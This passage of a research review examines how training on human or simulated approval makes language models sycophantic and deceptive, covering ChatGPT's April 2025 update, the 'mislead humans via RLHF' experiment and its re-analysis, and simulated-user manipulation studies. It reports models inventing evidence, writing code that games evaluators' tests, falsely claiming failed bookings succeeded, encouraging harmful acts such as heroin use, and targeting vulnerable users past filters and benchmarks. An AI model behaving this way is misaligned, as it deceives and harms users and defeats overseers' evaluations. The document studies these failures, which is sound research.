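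Hill and Valentino-DeVries are more definite, reporting that OpenAI's teams traced the problem to the weight given to exchanges that users had liked. That may well be right, but neither of OpenAI's posts describes training the same update without the new signal and comparing the two, which would settle the question.

There is also reason to doubt that the new signal was the whole cause. OpenAI went back to a version from late March, called GG. The company's chief executive, Sam Altman, said at the time that "the last couple of" updates had been too sycophantic, and the reporters count GG among them. If they are right, ChatGPT was already flattering people before the April changes.

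### Whether raters reward agreement

User ratings could only have had this effect if people tend to approve of agreement. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) gave early evidence of this tendency. They took 15,000 pairs of answers from a dataset in which crowdworkers had chosen the more helpful answer, and had GPT-4 compare each pair on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful or closer to the user's views. They then fitted a formula with a weight for each feature to predict the crowdworkers' choices, much like Chatbot Arena's correction for style.

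The formula correctly predicted 71.3% of the choices it had not been fitted to, making it roughly as accurate as a large reward model trained on the same data. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, though not always the most predictive. People also rewarded truthfulness. No single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points.

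Sharma and colleagues also tested the reward model behind Claude 2 on 266 misconceptions. They instructed a model to write convincing answers that agreed with the misconceptions, and the reward model scored these above a bare correction 95% of the time. A correction with an explanation usually scored higher than the agreeing answer, but on the hardest misconceptions it scored lower 45% of the time. Crowdworkers also preferred the explained corrections, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. The crowdworkers did not hold the misconceptions themselves, so their choices measure how well they could recognise a false argument rather than how much they enjoyed being agreed with.

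Training on such judgments had mixed results. During Claude 2's reinforcement learning, the model gave feedback that was more biased towards what users said they liked, and repeated users' mistakes more often. Best-of-N selection with the same reward model made two of three kinds of sycophancy less common. The model was already sycophantic before reinforcement learning began, so its earlier training had probably contributed.

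More recent work makes the raters' preference look weaker and more uneven. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) had a language model grade how much answers in three datasets agreed with users' claims, and whether the claims deserved agreement. The table gives the percentage of comparisons in which people chose the more agreeable answer minus the percentage in which they chose the less agreeable one.

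| Dataset | Who judged | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers imagining that they had written the request | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | Visitors to the site | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

In all three datasets, the most common result was that both answers agreed with the user equally. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that annotators do not generally prefer flattery, and that much of the preference for agreement comes from cases where the user was right. As with length, a reward model trained on such data may learn to reward agreement in general.

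Visitors to Chatbot Arena are the exception, as they preferred agreement most strongly when someone had made an invalid claim about morals or relationships. The gap among them also grew from 7.8 points when little was at stake to 16.3 when a lot was, while among the crowdworkers it shrank from 12.5 to 2.9. People writing about their own lives seem to want agreement most when the stakes are high. OpenAI's thumbs-up data came from users like these, so data from paid annotators may understate how much the new signal rewarded flattery.

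Some agreement may not come from human raters. Developers now often have language models judge responses against written criteria. Bhattacharjee and colleagues picked values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, that seemed likely to favour flattery when criteria emphasised them. A small model trained on criteria that emphasised these values was 2.95 percentage points more likely to agree inappropriately than one trained on criteria that de-emphasised them. Values chosen at random sometimes increased inappropriate agreement and sometimes reduced it.

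### What agreement does to people's judgment

The clearest evidence of harm comes from Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. They compared how 11 models and people responded to requests for personal advice and related questions, and found that the models endorsed the user's actions 49% more often than people did. They then ran three experiments with 2,405 participants.

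In two of these, participants imagined being in a dispute where an online community had judged them to be in the wrong, then read a reply that either backed them or disagreed. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives over eight rounds of live chat. Those who talked to the agreeable model rated themselves about 1 point more in the right, on a 1-to-7 scale, than those who talked to the disagreeable one. They were also about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger in the imagined disputes: 1.5 to 2 points for being in the right and 1 to 1.5 points for willingness to repair the relationship.

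These figures probably overstate what flattery does compared with a balanced answer. For the live chats, the researchers instructed one model to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other to treat them as unreasonable, unjustified and morally unacceptable, according to the preprint of the same title (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025). The experiment therefore compared approval with condemnation. The researchers acknowledge the lack of a neutral condition and explain that readers often took neutral answers as approval.

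Studies that do include an ordinary assistant find smaller effects. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) had 200 people discuss topics such as a four-day working week with one of four versions of a model. One version prioritised accuracy, two were sycophantic to different degrees, and one had no special instructions. The four groups did not differ significantly in how often people changed their opinions, though people were more likely to lose confidence after talking to the accurate version than to the ordinary one. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) reports that conversations with an ordinary chatbot made people's choices less polarised, even though the chatbot was sycophantic on average. Flattery seems to do the most damage when people ask whether they behaved well, and may do little in discussions of public policy.

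Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. These reports can't separate the effect of flattery from that of an illness already under way, and they don't concern HH alone, since users had GG both before and after it.

### Whether people prefer flattery

In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, participants rated the agreeable replies 9–15% higher in quality. In the live chat they also trusted the agreeable model more and were 13% more likely to say they would use it again.

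When people can choose, they still tend to prefer an assistant that agrees with them, though not overwhelmingly. In an experiment from *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people tried a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging assistant, and 54.6% wanted to keep talking to the sycophantic one. They tended to say that it understood them best, not that its advice was the most useful.

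People's preference for flattery also seems to level off. Naveed and Fain found that people were less satisfied with the accurate version of their model than with the other three and thought it less respectful, but did not rate the sycophantic versions significantly higher than the ordinary one. The ordinary version already agreed with users' stated views 71.7% of the time on one benchmark, compared with 54.8% for the accurate version and 89.5% for the most sycophantic. Developers may therefore gain nothing by making models more flattering than they normally are today, but making them less flattering may still make users less satisfied.

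### The case for calling flattery shallow

Flattery fits the critics' prediction in several ways. It is an old trick, a starting model can already do it, and the policy only has to find the user's opinion in the prompt and support it.

Outsiders also recognise sycophancy easily. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), people rated chatbots designed to be sycophantic more than two standard deviations higher for sycophancy than the others, a very large difference. The public noticed HH's sycophancy within a weekend. In one example from Hill and Valentino-DeVries, a user jokingly proposed a café that served soggy cereal, and the model answered that the idea had potential.

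Those who think flattery is a deeper exploit can point out that it changes with the user, passed a leading developer's tests, and still works on people who know about it. Passing the tests is the weakest of these reasons, because even crude flattery can pass a test that doesn't measure sycophancy, and the A/B test relied on the same kind of user approval that the training had rewarded.

The evidence about people who know that a model may be flattering them is more troubling. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 2,610 people discuss their own conflicts with a sycophantic model. Some saw a banner throughout the chat, warning that the model might validate them even when they were wrong. The warning slightly reduced their trust in the model, but did not make them more willing to repair the relationship. Nor did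 it reliably weaken their belief that they were in the right, though the results don't rule out a reduction of up to about a fifth of a standard deviation. The paper also cites earlier findings that flattery influences people even when they recognise it as insincere.

*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) gives a theoretical argument for the same conclusion. It models a perfectly rational user whose confidence in a false belief can grow over a conversation. This is less likely if the user knows the chatbot's strategy, but it can still happen, even if the chatbot states only facts.

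### Flattery on the five measures

Flattery is more tailored to the user than length or a confident tone, because users with opposite opinions get opposite answers. Sharma and colleagues found that assistants praised the same poem or argument more if the user claimed to like it and less if the user disliked it. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models a profile of the user just before the question, inappropriate agreement rose by 7 percentage points, but even a conversation with a different person increased agreement. The same rule, agreeing with the user, also works on everyone, whereas a skilled fraudster would work out what someone hoped to hear before they said it.

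People often miss flattery directed at them, though outsiders spot it quickly. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), novices worked on a problem-solving task with two chatbots, one of them sycophantic, and the great majority couldn't tell the two apart. Participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments often described the agreeable model as objective, fair or honest. This may help explain why HH did well with users who saw only their own conversations and badly once people began sharing examples online.

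It has only one part. Several changes in training may have been needed to produce HH, but the exploit itself was a single habit.

Flattery is easy to detect when someone other than the flattered person checks for it. One of Naveed and Fain's benchmarks describes the same quarrel from each side and counts how often a model tells both people that they are in the right, a test any user could run. The flattered person's own vigilance is a much weaker check, as the warning labels showed.

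Flattery least resembles a trivial trick in the size of its effect, although its advantage in any one comparison is modest. Suppose that agreement wins 56 comparisons in 100, about the largest effect that Sharma and colleagues found for any feature. That corresponds to a reward advantage of 0.24 points. Under the formula for the ideal result of training, with the same pressure towards reward as in the earlier example ($\beta$ at about 12), this multiplies the odds of agreement by 18, so a habit that appears in 5% of answers would then appear in nearly half. Even a simple exploit, based on a preference that raters might barely notice in themselves, can therefore change a model's behaviour greatly. In April 2025, ChatGPT had some 500 million users a week.

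## The experiment on misleading human evaluators, and its re-analysis

OpenAI learned that users liked its April 2025 update, but not how many falsehoods it led them to accept. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) measured this kind of harm by counting the wrong answers that paid evaluators accepted before and after approval training. Training barely improved the models' accuracy, but the evaluators accepted many more of the wrong answers. Other researchers later examined the code and found serious faults in the training, which change what the result means.

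### Two tasks and three rewards

The first task came from QuALITY, a set of reading-comprehension questions about passages that average 5,000 tokens. Wen and colleagues kept two of the four answers to each question, the right one and the most tempting wrong one. The model had to choose one and argue for it. The second task came from APPS, a collection of difficult programming problems. The model had to write a Python program, which counted as correct only if it passed every test supplied with the problem (34 on average).

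The researchers used models with 7 billion parameters, Llama 2 for reading and Deepseek-Coder for programming. They first trained each one to imitate example solutions, and the result served as the starting model. They then applied reinforcement learning with three different rewards:

- Task-specific reward, for reading. A reward model learned from people's verdicts on answers and arguments in an earlier study, which had set no time limit.
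- General reward, for reading. A reward model learned from about 39,000 comparisons that visitors to Chatbot Arena had made.
- Test reward, for programming. A program earned 1 if it passed the two simplest tests for its problem, and 0 otherwise.

Wen and colleagues had too few human verdicts on programs to train a reward model, so they designed the test reward to imitate how their evaluators checked code. In a pilot study, the evaluators wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. The resulting reward correlated with the evaluators' verdicts at 0.59, nearly as well as the evaluators agreed with each other (0.63) and better than true correctness did (0.49).

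For the reading task, the researchers hired 45 native English speakers, most of them teachers, writers, editors or students. They kept 35 after a trial round, dropping people who were often wrong, particularly those who agreed with whatever the model argued. For programming they hired 20 people, mainly students of computer science or electronic engineering, and kept 10. Some of those they didn't keep had submitted verdicts that read as if ChatGPT had written them.

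Reading evaluators had three minutes with the full passage, the question and the model's answer. Programming evaluators had ten minutes and could run the program on their own tests. An accurate verdict earned a reading evaluator $3 instead of $1.50, and a programming evaluator up to $9 per program. The evaluators didn't know whether an output came from the starting model or the trained one.

### How many wrong answers people accepted

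| Training reward | False positive rate before training | False positive rate after training | Increase | Evaluators' error rate, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task-specific (reading) | 41.0% | 65.1% | 24.1 points | 42.9%, 58.5% |
| General (reading) | 46.7% | 70.2% | 23.5 points | 40.8%, 48.2% |
| Tests (programming) | 29.6% | 47.9% | 18.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% |

The error rate counts both accepting wrong answers and rejecting correct ones. Random guessing would be wrong half the time, since each question has two possible answers. Evaluators of the model trained on the task-specific reward did worse than that, even though they had the passage in front of them and money at stake. They were also more often completely confident when they accepted a wrong answer. Programming evaluators became more confident too, but their confidence mostly went no higher than 75%.

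Laziness doesn't explain the errors. Evaluators on the reading task used their full three minutes both before and after the model was trained, while those on the programming task spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests. The error rate rose for 71%, 76% and 90% of evaluators under the three rewards, so a few gullible people can't explain the errors either.

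But the samples were fairly small. Wen and colleagues calculated the false positive rates using only questions that both the starting model and the trained model got wrong, which seems to leave about 100 questions per reward. If each output received one verdict, the margin of error on each increase is about 13 percentage points either way. The increase in individual evaluators' error rates was clearly significant for reading (p = 0.003 under both rewards) but barely significant for programming (p = 0.049), which had ten evaluators.

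As a control, the researchers trained models directly on correctness and had people judge the answers to 160 of the questions. Accuracy rose, and the false positive rate increased much less than under the three flawed rewards. The effect therefore depends on what training rewards, not just on the use of reinforcement learning.

### What the trained models did differently

On the reading task, the starting model already invented evidence, but some of it was nonsensical or irrelevant to the answer it was defending. The trained models invented more convincing evidence. In one case, a trained model defended a wrong answer about open-access publishing with statistics that put the economic benefit of open access at billions of dollars a year. Wen and colleagues describe these statistics as fabricated. The evaluator agreed with the answer and cited the statistics as a reason.

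Training also made the arguments more consistent. The starting model sometimes switched from defending one answer to defending the other, which evaluators noticed immediately, while the trained models kept to one answer. Their faulty reasoning was also harder to spot because each step seemed to follow from the one before. Some of their quotations were real but selective, so an evaluator who checked them would find them in the passage.

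In programming, the trained model wrote wrong programs that passed all three to five of an evaluator's tests, while the starting model's wrong programs typically failed the first one. The trained model's code was also harder to follow, with more branching and fewer separate, named functions. For one problem, the starting model's program passed 58.1% of the full set of tests and the trained model's passed 32.6%. The evaluator found the mistake in the starting model's program by reading it. The evaluator couldn't follow the trained model's program and wrote three tests for it, all of which it passed.

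Evaluators often began by looking for lines that would crash on unusual inputs. The starting model's program for a problem about giving change at a cinema had such a line, and the evaluator caught it. The trained model's program was also wrong, but it had no such line and passed five tests.

Wen and colleagues suggest that the model may have learned to predict the tests that people write. A simpler explanation, which doesn't require the model to represent the evaluators, is that training rewarded programs that passed easy tests. People with ten minutes also write easy tests, so a program selected to pass the training tests will often pass theirs too.

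The researchers also tried a detector that examines a model's internal activity. In earlier work, a similar detector had almost perfectly identified faulty programs written by a model deliberately trained to produce them in response to a trigger. On Wen and colleagues' own trained model, the detector did little better than guessing. We would expect this result if the model had no internal record of misleading anyone, but such detectors can fail for many other reasons.

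### Faults in the training code

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, set out to extend the experiment but came to question it. When they repeated the training for the reading task, the reward rose and accuracy fell slightly, as in the original. But each resulting model answered about 98% of questions with one letter, either A or B. The starting model that Wen and colleagues had released already answered B 88.5% of the time.

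The reason was in the code, which cut each passage to fit a limit of 482 tokens, less than a tenth of the average length. Chandna and colleagues had GPT-4o compare the full and shortened passages. It judged that 86–88% of the shortened ones didn't contain enough information to determine the right answer, so the policy could only guess on most questions.

The code gave the reward models even less information. They received the question, the two answers and the policy's argument, but no part of the passage. They could score how plausible an argument sounded but could not check it against the passage, so they could not distinguish an invented quotation from a real one. The human evaluators did receive the full passage, but only after training was over.

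The original paper doesn't discuss either restriction. A table in its appendix leaves the passage out of both the reward model's inputs and the policy's inputs, which means few readers would have noticed a problem.

The programming task had a milder version of the same fault. The experiment's code cut off problem descriptions after 384 tokens, which affected about a third of them, and limited the model's programs to the same length. Chandna and colleagues point out that the limit on programs may have favoured dense code, since a program that runs past it loses its ending and fails. The model may therefore have written unreadable programs because of the limit, not because of the evaluators.

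### The corrected run

Chandna and colleagues retrained a model on the reading task with the general reward, giving the full passage to both the policy and the reward model. Llama 2 can't process passages of that length, so they switched to Llama 3.1. They also rewrote the reward model's instructions and had the policy reason before answering instead of justifying its answer afterward. Both reward and accuracy rose during training, with accuracy going from 49% to 72%. In the original experiment, accuracy had gone from about 52% to about 50%.

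They then brought back the shortened passages and the reward model that doesn't see the passage, but kept the other changes. Accuracy stayed close to chance. They still found no reward hacking, which they define as reward going up while accuracy goes down.

This last result weakens Chandna and colleagues' explanation. They attribute the reward hacking in the original run entirely to the missing passages, but it didn't come back when they removed the passages again, so the missing text can't have been enough to cause it. The newer model or the new instructions must also have made a difference, and they acknowledge that they didn't separate the two.

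The new instructions describe an automatic check that compares each quotation with the passage and labels it verified or unverified, and the reward model is told not to trust unverified quotations. If the check ran as described, then even when the reward model couldn't see the passage, a policy could no longer gain much by inventing quotations, which the original models had relied on.

Their definition of reward hacking is also narrower than the effect Wen and colleagues measured. If a policy guessed at random throughout training but learned to argue more persuasively for its guesses, its reward would rise while its accuracy stayed flat. This wouldn't count as reward hacking under their definition, but it could still raise the false positive rate.

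### What remains untested

Chandna and colleagues did not repeat any of the human studies, so nobody has measured how often people accept the corrected model's wrong answers, which still make up 28% of the total. Higher accuracy doesn't settle this, because the false positive rate is measured only on wrong answers. If that rate rose from 41% to 65%, as it did under the original task-specific reward, answers that were both wrong and accepted would fall slightly, from about 21% of all answers to about 18%. Users would be a little better off overall but would find the remaining errors much harder to catch.

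They did not retrain with the task-specific reward either, though they see no reason it would avoid the same problems, since that reward model never received a passage, even when it was being trained to predict people's verdicts. They did not retrain the programming model, and only checked the starting model's accuracy and counted how many problem descriptions and example solutions exceeded the limits. A single corrected run on the reading task took about three days on eight high-end GPUs, and they had a tight academic budget.

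The faults cast less doubt on the programming result than on the reading result. About two thirds of the problem descriptions were complete, and a correct program that fitted within the limit always earned the full reward. In an earlier version of the re-analysis (2025), posted on the forum LessWrong, Chandna and colleagues say they would be somewhat surprised if the faults explained most of the effect in programming. However, the statistical evidence is weakest for this task. Jiaxin Wen has published the trained model as *MisleadLM-code* (2024), so other researchers could at least show its programs to more people and give them more time.

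### The original authors' reply

In a reply included in the LessWrong post, Wen and colleagues don't dispute the facts about the code but disagree about what those facts imply. They describe the experiment as a "model organism", a system built to exhibit a problem so that researchers can study it, and say that flawed rewards were part of the design. They nevertheless consider the deception of human evaluators unintended, because they never instructed the model to deceive, trained it on examples of deception or explicitly rewarded deception.

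They also defend the set-up as realistic, because real raters have little time and can't check every claim against a long article. A reward model without the article stands in for such a rater, and earlier studies had also used judges who lacked the passage. They defend the shortened inputs by saying that popular training software commonly cuts text, and that many companies can't afford to train on long passages even if the leading developers can.

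The first part of this reply is fair, since a reward can be easy to exploit without anyone wanting the exploit. But the paper was presented as a study of what emerges from "standard, innocuous practices", not of a deliberately weakened set-up, and it contrasted itself with earlier work that used rewards designed to be hacked. Readers had no way of knowing that the policy usually couldn't have answered correctly.

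The argument about realism is stronger for the reward model than for the policy. Raters often approve claims without checking them, though even a rater in a hurry can occasionally look something up. The judges in the earlier studies also had help, such as a tool that verified quotations or an opponent who argued for the other answer. A developer who wanted a model to answer questions about a document would normally let the model read it.

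The human measurements stand, because the faults explain why the models learned to argue as they did and don't affect whether the arguments worked on people who had the passage. But the experiment supports a narrower claim than the original one. It shows that a small model can learn, without being told to deceive, to make its errors much harder for motivated people to catch. It doesn't show that ordinary RLHF usually has this effect, or how large the effect would be.

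Other evidence suggests that the experiment was right about the general direction of the effect. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) applied RLHF to a model and compared it with the original on the Marketplace benchmark. Empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and misleading use of true statements all became more common, while over 80% of responses earned the top satisfaction rating, a 48% increase. However, these figures don't measure how many wrong answers people accepted. Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for human feedback creates incentives to mislead. They doubt only that the experiment they re-analysed shows much about how often those incentives take effect.

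### When honest work cannot earn reward

The argument that approval training produces deep exploits assumes that some exploits pay better than honest work. In the original reading task, honest work could hardly pay at all. A simple formula separates the two reasons. Let the average reward for a policy's answers be

$$R = s + \lambda q$$

where $q$ is the share of answers that are right, $\lambda$ is the extra reward for a right answer over an equally convincing wrong one, and $s$ is the reward for sounding convincing. Training encourages careful reading only if reading can raise $q$ and if $\lambda$ is above zero. The shortened passages held $q$ near one half on most questions, and the missing passage kept $\lambda$ near zero. That left $s$ as almost the only thing training could improve. The policy was in much the same position as a cuckoo chick, which has nothing honest to offer its hosts.

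Wen and colleagues' control run suggests that the passage missing from the reward model's input may have been the more serious of the two faults. When they rewarded correctness directly, accuracy rose. They don't specify whether that run used the same shortened passages, but if it did, the policy could still improve once right answers received more reward than wrong ones.

The task format made honesty even harder, because a policy that didn't know the answer couldn't say so and had to pick a letter and argue for it. Even where a model can admit ignorance, the reward may discourage it. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) conjectures that this happens in training that rewards only a correct final answer, where a model that doesn't know the answer can earn reward only by guessing.

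A separate project found the same pattern in a task with no human judges. *Kevin* (2025) trained models to write fast programs for graphics processors. A 7-billion-parameter model often copied the reference solution it was supposed to replace. The researchers explain that the model rarely or never wrote a working program itself, so the copies were probably the only outputs that earned reward, and training strengthened them disproportionately. They switched to a more capable 32-billion-parameter model, which could earn reward by writing working programs itself.

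The stronger model still found a shortcut. Its task was to combine several operations into one efficient program, but it combined only the easy ones and left the ones that take the most computation unchanged. The researchers had to tighten the rules again. So giving a model a way to earn reward honestly removes one cause of exploits, but an exploit can still be easier than doing the full task.

The formula leads to the same conclusion. Suppose that $\lambda$ is 1, that careful reading raises $q$ from 0.5 to 0.75, which adds 0.25 points, and that a more convincing style of argument adds 0.2. A policy can learn both and gain 0.45. On the quarter of questions it still gets wrong, the more convincing style helps to hide the mistake. Training would favour honest work over persuasion only if the two competed, for instance because honest arguments have to mention the evidence against an answer.

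The original experiment is therefore weak evidence about how often approval training leads to deception, because there was no honest alternative competing with it. It is better evidence about which exploits training can find, the premise that critics dispute most. Because almost all the training pressure was on persuasion, a weak search had an unusually good chance of finding an elaborate exploit. It found better versions of what the starting model already did, and those were enough to mislead careful people working under time limits. The programming task is closer to normal conditions because correct programs earned full reward, but programs that handled only the simple cases earned just as much and were presumably easier to write.

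### Rating the arguments and the programs

The policies received no information about who would judge them, so they could not tailor their exploits to individuals. The programming exploit does fit many evaluators' habit of writing a few simple tests, but the researchers had built this habit into the reward.

The evidence for concealment is much better than the evidence for flattery or padding. Evaluators were looking for mistakes, had a financial reason to find them, and sometimes became more certain as they made errors.

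Both exploits have several parts. A successful wrong answer combines a choice, supporting evidence that may be invented and an argument that doesn't contradict itself. Each part probably raised the reward by itself, so training could strengthen them separately. The programs are stranger, because their two features work together like a planned deception even though the reward depended only on passing the tests. Hard-to-read code leads evaluators to rely on tests, and passing easy tests then satisfies them. The code may have become hard to read because dense code fitted the length limit, or because programs patched together to handle simple cases were also hard to read.

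A thorough check would probably expose the exploits that survive a short one. Searching the passage reveals an invented quotation, and running the full set of tests reveals a faulty program. But evaluators had only three minutes for a passage of 5,000 tokens, which would take most people around fifteen minutes to read. Even before approval training, evaluators on the reading task were wrong more than 40% of the time, so their checking was already weak. Wen and colleagues didn't vary the time limit or the evaluators' expertise, so it isn't known how quickly the advantage would disappear with more of either.

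The effect is large, at 18 to 24 points on the false positive rate. Chandna and colleagues think the faults in training probably inflated it significantly. Repeating the human study on a properly trained model would show by how much.

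## Training on simulated user feedback

Users reveal much more about themselves to a chatbot than paid evaluators do. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) studied what training finds when it can use that information. Other language models played the users in this experiment, whereas OpenAI's April 2025 update used ratings from real people. The researchers could therefore let harmful behaviour develop without hurting anyone, but they had to decide in advance what the users would approve of.

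### What the model learned in four settings

The starting model was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot that Meta had already trained to behave safely. In each round, the model held 160 conversations, each beginning from a different situation. A second language model rated the replies from 1 to 10 from the user's point of view. The researchers treated the ten best-rated conversations as thumbs up and the ten worst-rated as thumbs down, and discarded the rest. They then trained the chatbot to make replies like those in the top ten more likely and those in the bottom ten less likely, and began the next round with the updated model.

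In the therapy setting, users wanted support for something harmful, such as gambling, theft or a return to drugs, and the policy learned to give it. In one conversation from the paper (Williams, Carroll et al., ICLR 2025), a chef who used to take heroin has a food critic coming that evening, and the trained model tells him that a small dose is a great idea.

In the booking setting, the model tried to reserve a flight, hotel, restaurant or event, and the attempt always failed. Only the model received the error message. Users tended to give low ratings when the model mentioned the error, and it learned to avoid mentioning it by claiming that the booking had succeeded, questioning whether the user really wanted to go, or asking for more details as though it hadn't tried yet.

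In the advice setting, users were unsure whether to take a risk for the first time. A separate language model estimated how likely each user was to go ahead. Users who did reported a good experience, which tended to raise their ratings for the rest of the conversation. The trained model learned to leave out the bad consequences, and users took the risk much more often. When one user was considering skipping a dose of the medicine that stops the body from rejecting a transplanted organ, the trained model suggested taking a break from it, and the user did.

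In the politics setting, the starting model already agreed with users a great deal. Training made it agree even more, until it endorsed the most extreme views. It told one user that violence was "absolutely necessary in politics" and praised Stalin's results.

The same kinds of behaviour developed in three models from Google's Gemma 2 family.

### Singling out 2% of users

In the main experiment every user was "gameable", meaning harmful replies could win their approval. Williams and colleagues thought this especially unrealistic for therapy, so they added users who gave high ratings to replies that discouraged harmful behaviour. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the policy learned to encourage those users' harmful wishes while giving everyone else proper advice.

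To see why this pays, suppose that encouragement gains $g$ points of approval from a gameable user and loses $l$ points with anyone else, and that a share $p$ of users are gameable. If the policy can't tell users apart, encouragement raises the average rating only if

$$p\,g > (1-p)\,l$$

With $p$ at 2%, the gain would have to be more than 49 times the loss. But if something in the prompt identifies gameable users perfectly, the policy can encourage only them, which raises its expected reward however rare they are.

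The prompts in this experiment included notes about each user that almost perfectly identified the gameable ones, describing them as dependent on the chatbot or easily convinced by it. Williams and colleagues tested whether the policy needed such an obvious signal, using a population in which half the users were gameable. In one version, the notes differed only in the user's favourite colour, which was red for gameable users and blue for the others. The policy learned to exploit the gameable users faster than it had with the notes about gullibility. The researchers suggest that describing someone as gullible may make a safety-trained model more careful.

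In another version, both groups opened with the same messages, so the policy could distinguish them only by their later replies. Three quarters of the conversations with gameable users became harmful, compared with 20% of those with other users. When the only cues were subtle differences in the opening message, the policy had trouble telling users apart after one exchange but not after two.

The policy therefore doesn't need to label or understand vulnerability, since a favourite colour works just as well as a cue. But none of these checks shows that it could find a 2% minority from subtle cues. Suppose a cue correctly classifies 90% of gameable users and 90% of everyone else. Among 1,000 people, it would correctly flag 18 of the 20 who are gameable and wrongly flag 98 of the other 980. Only about one flagged user in six would be gameable, so encouraging every flagged user would lower the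 average rating unless the gain from each gameable user was over five times the loss from each of the others.

Making a model less honest in general may take more biased feedback than this. *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally* (2025) reports that another small model, trained with a similar method, became substantially less honest when nearly 40% of the feedback was biased.

Targeted behaviour is also hard for developers to detect. Williams and colleagues ran their trained models on public tests for sycophancy and toxic language, and the scores often barely changed even when every user in training had been gameable. The model trained with 2% gameable users showed no difference from the starting model. Such tests don't include the cue that triggers the behaviour.

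### Filtering out the lies

Developers might try to remove harmful conversations before the policy learns from them. Williams and colleagues tested four versions of a filter that used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to reject such conversations. Filtering often reduced harmful behaviour, but no version worked well in every setting.

In the booking setting, the filter stopped the policy from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded. The policy instead learned to talk users out of booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. A user who drops the idea never finds out that the booking failed. The filter mostly missed this, even though the researchers had let it read the hidden error messages and had told it that concealing an error from the user was deception.

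Even without the filter, casting doubt on the trip was one of the policy's three ways of avoiding the error. The filter removed the most direct way of pleasing the user, and training then strengthened this tactic, which remained. The prompts may also have contributed, since some error messages ended with an instruction not to suggest buying tickets after an error. Even so, the filter had much the same effect as hosts that reject crude cuckoo eggs.

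Filtering failed for a different reason in the therapy and politics settings. The filter removed the worst conversations, but the policy still became harmful after learning from the borderline ones that passed. These were much milder than what the policy went on to produce. Training on mild encouragement that passes as harmless can thus lead to behaviour that the filter would reject.

Adding ordinary safety examples to the training data also did little, even when they made up three quarters of it. In the therapy setting, these examples improved the model's results on the public tests without making it much less harmful to users.

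### How little searching it took

Williams and colleagues were surprised that harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds, because the policy explored only by random sampling and the highest-rated replies often contradicted its earlier safety training.

Keeping only the extremes makes rare behaviour spread quickly. If one conversation in 160 contains a harmful reply and the user rates it highly, such replies make up 0.6% of the policy's output but 10% of the examples it learns to imitate. A reply that occurs once in a thousand conversations has a 15% chance of appearing in a given round and an 80% chance of appearing within ten rounds.

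In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) argue that this selection of extremes picks up strategies that other methods would miss. They rebuilt the therapy, advice and politics settings with 11 models and used a method that compares five replies to the same prompt. Because this method can reinforce only what a policy produces fairly regularly for that prompt, they expected safety training to protect more.

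In the therapy setting, two 7-billion-parameter models without safety training learned to exploit gameable users about as much as the smallest chatbots did, while safety-trained chatbots of the same size learned to do so only slightly or not at all. This supports the critics' view that the starting model limits which exploits training can find. But the protection depended on the setting. Larger chatbots were less harmful than smaller ones in therapy but more harmful in the other two settings.

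The starting model's behaviour was also a poor guide to what it would learn. One chatbot with 4 billion parameters treated gameable and other therapy users alike before training and for the first half of it. Then it changed abruptly, and by the end it exploited gameable users more than two smaller models from the same family did. A developer who sampled the starting model, or stopped checking halfway through, would have seen no sign of this exploitation.

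These experiments are good evidence that a local search need not stay close to the behaviour that safety training instilled, but weaker evidence that it finds anything elaborate. The starting model could already produce sympathetic replies to someone who wanted to drink, and a small change in wording is enough to make such a reply give permission.

### What the researchers built into the rewards

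These settings rewarded manipulation because the researchers designed them to. In the overspending part of the therapy setting, they told the model rating the replies that a gameable user "would like the chatbot to affirm their decision to overspend". They also told it that users hate replies that refuse to engage with them. For bookings, its instructions included "The user doesn't like errors."

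The booking policy had almost no honest way to earn a high rating because every booking attempt failed. This resembles the reading task in which most passages were too short to reveal the answer. The researchers also told the policy that users couldn't see error messages and wouldn't know about an error unless the policy mentioned it, so it didn't have to discover the weakness it exploited. However, they had told it not to provide ticket details after an error.

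Honest replies had a better chance of earning high ratings in the therapy setting. Eshuijs and colleagues found that replies there could be rated highly whether or not they encouraged harm, and that asking the user a question raised the rating. Policies that exploited gameable users in this setting could have earned high ratings without encouraging harm, so their behaviour is more informative than the false bookings.

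Williams and colleagues acknowledge that it is unrealistic for a tool to always fail and for harmful acts to always turn out well. They argue that their results matter as long as a small minority of real users would reward harmful replies, because a policy can learn to target that minority. This is plausible, given how strongly visitors to Chatbot Arena preferred agreement about their own relationships. But the simulated users followed their instructions consistently, whereas real people who want permission to gamble may thank the chatbot and later regret it, or not rate it at all.

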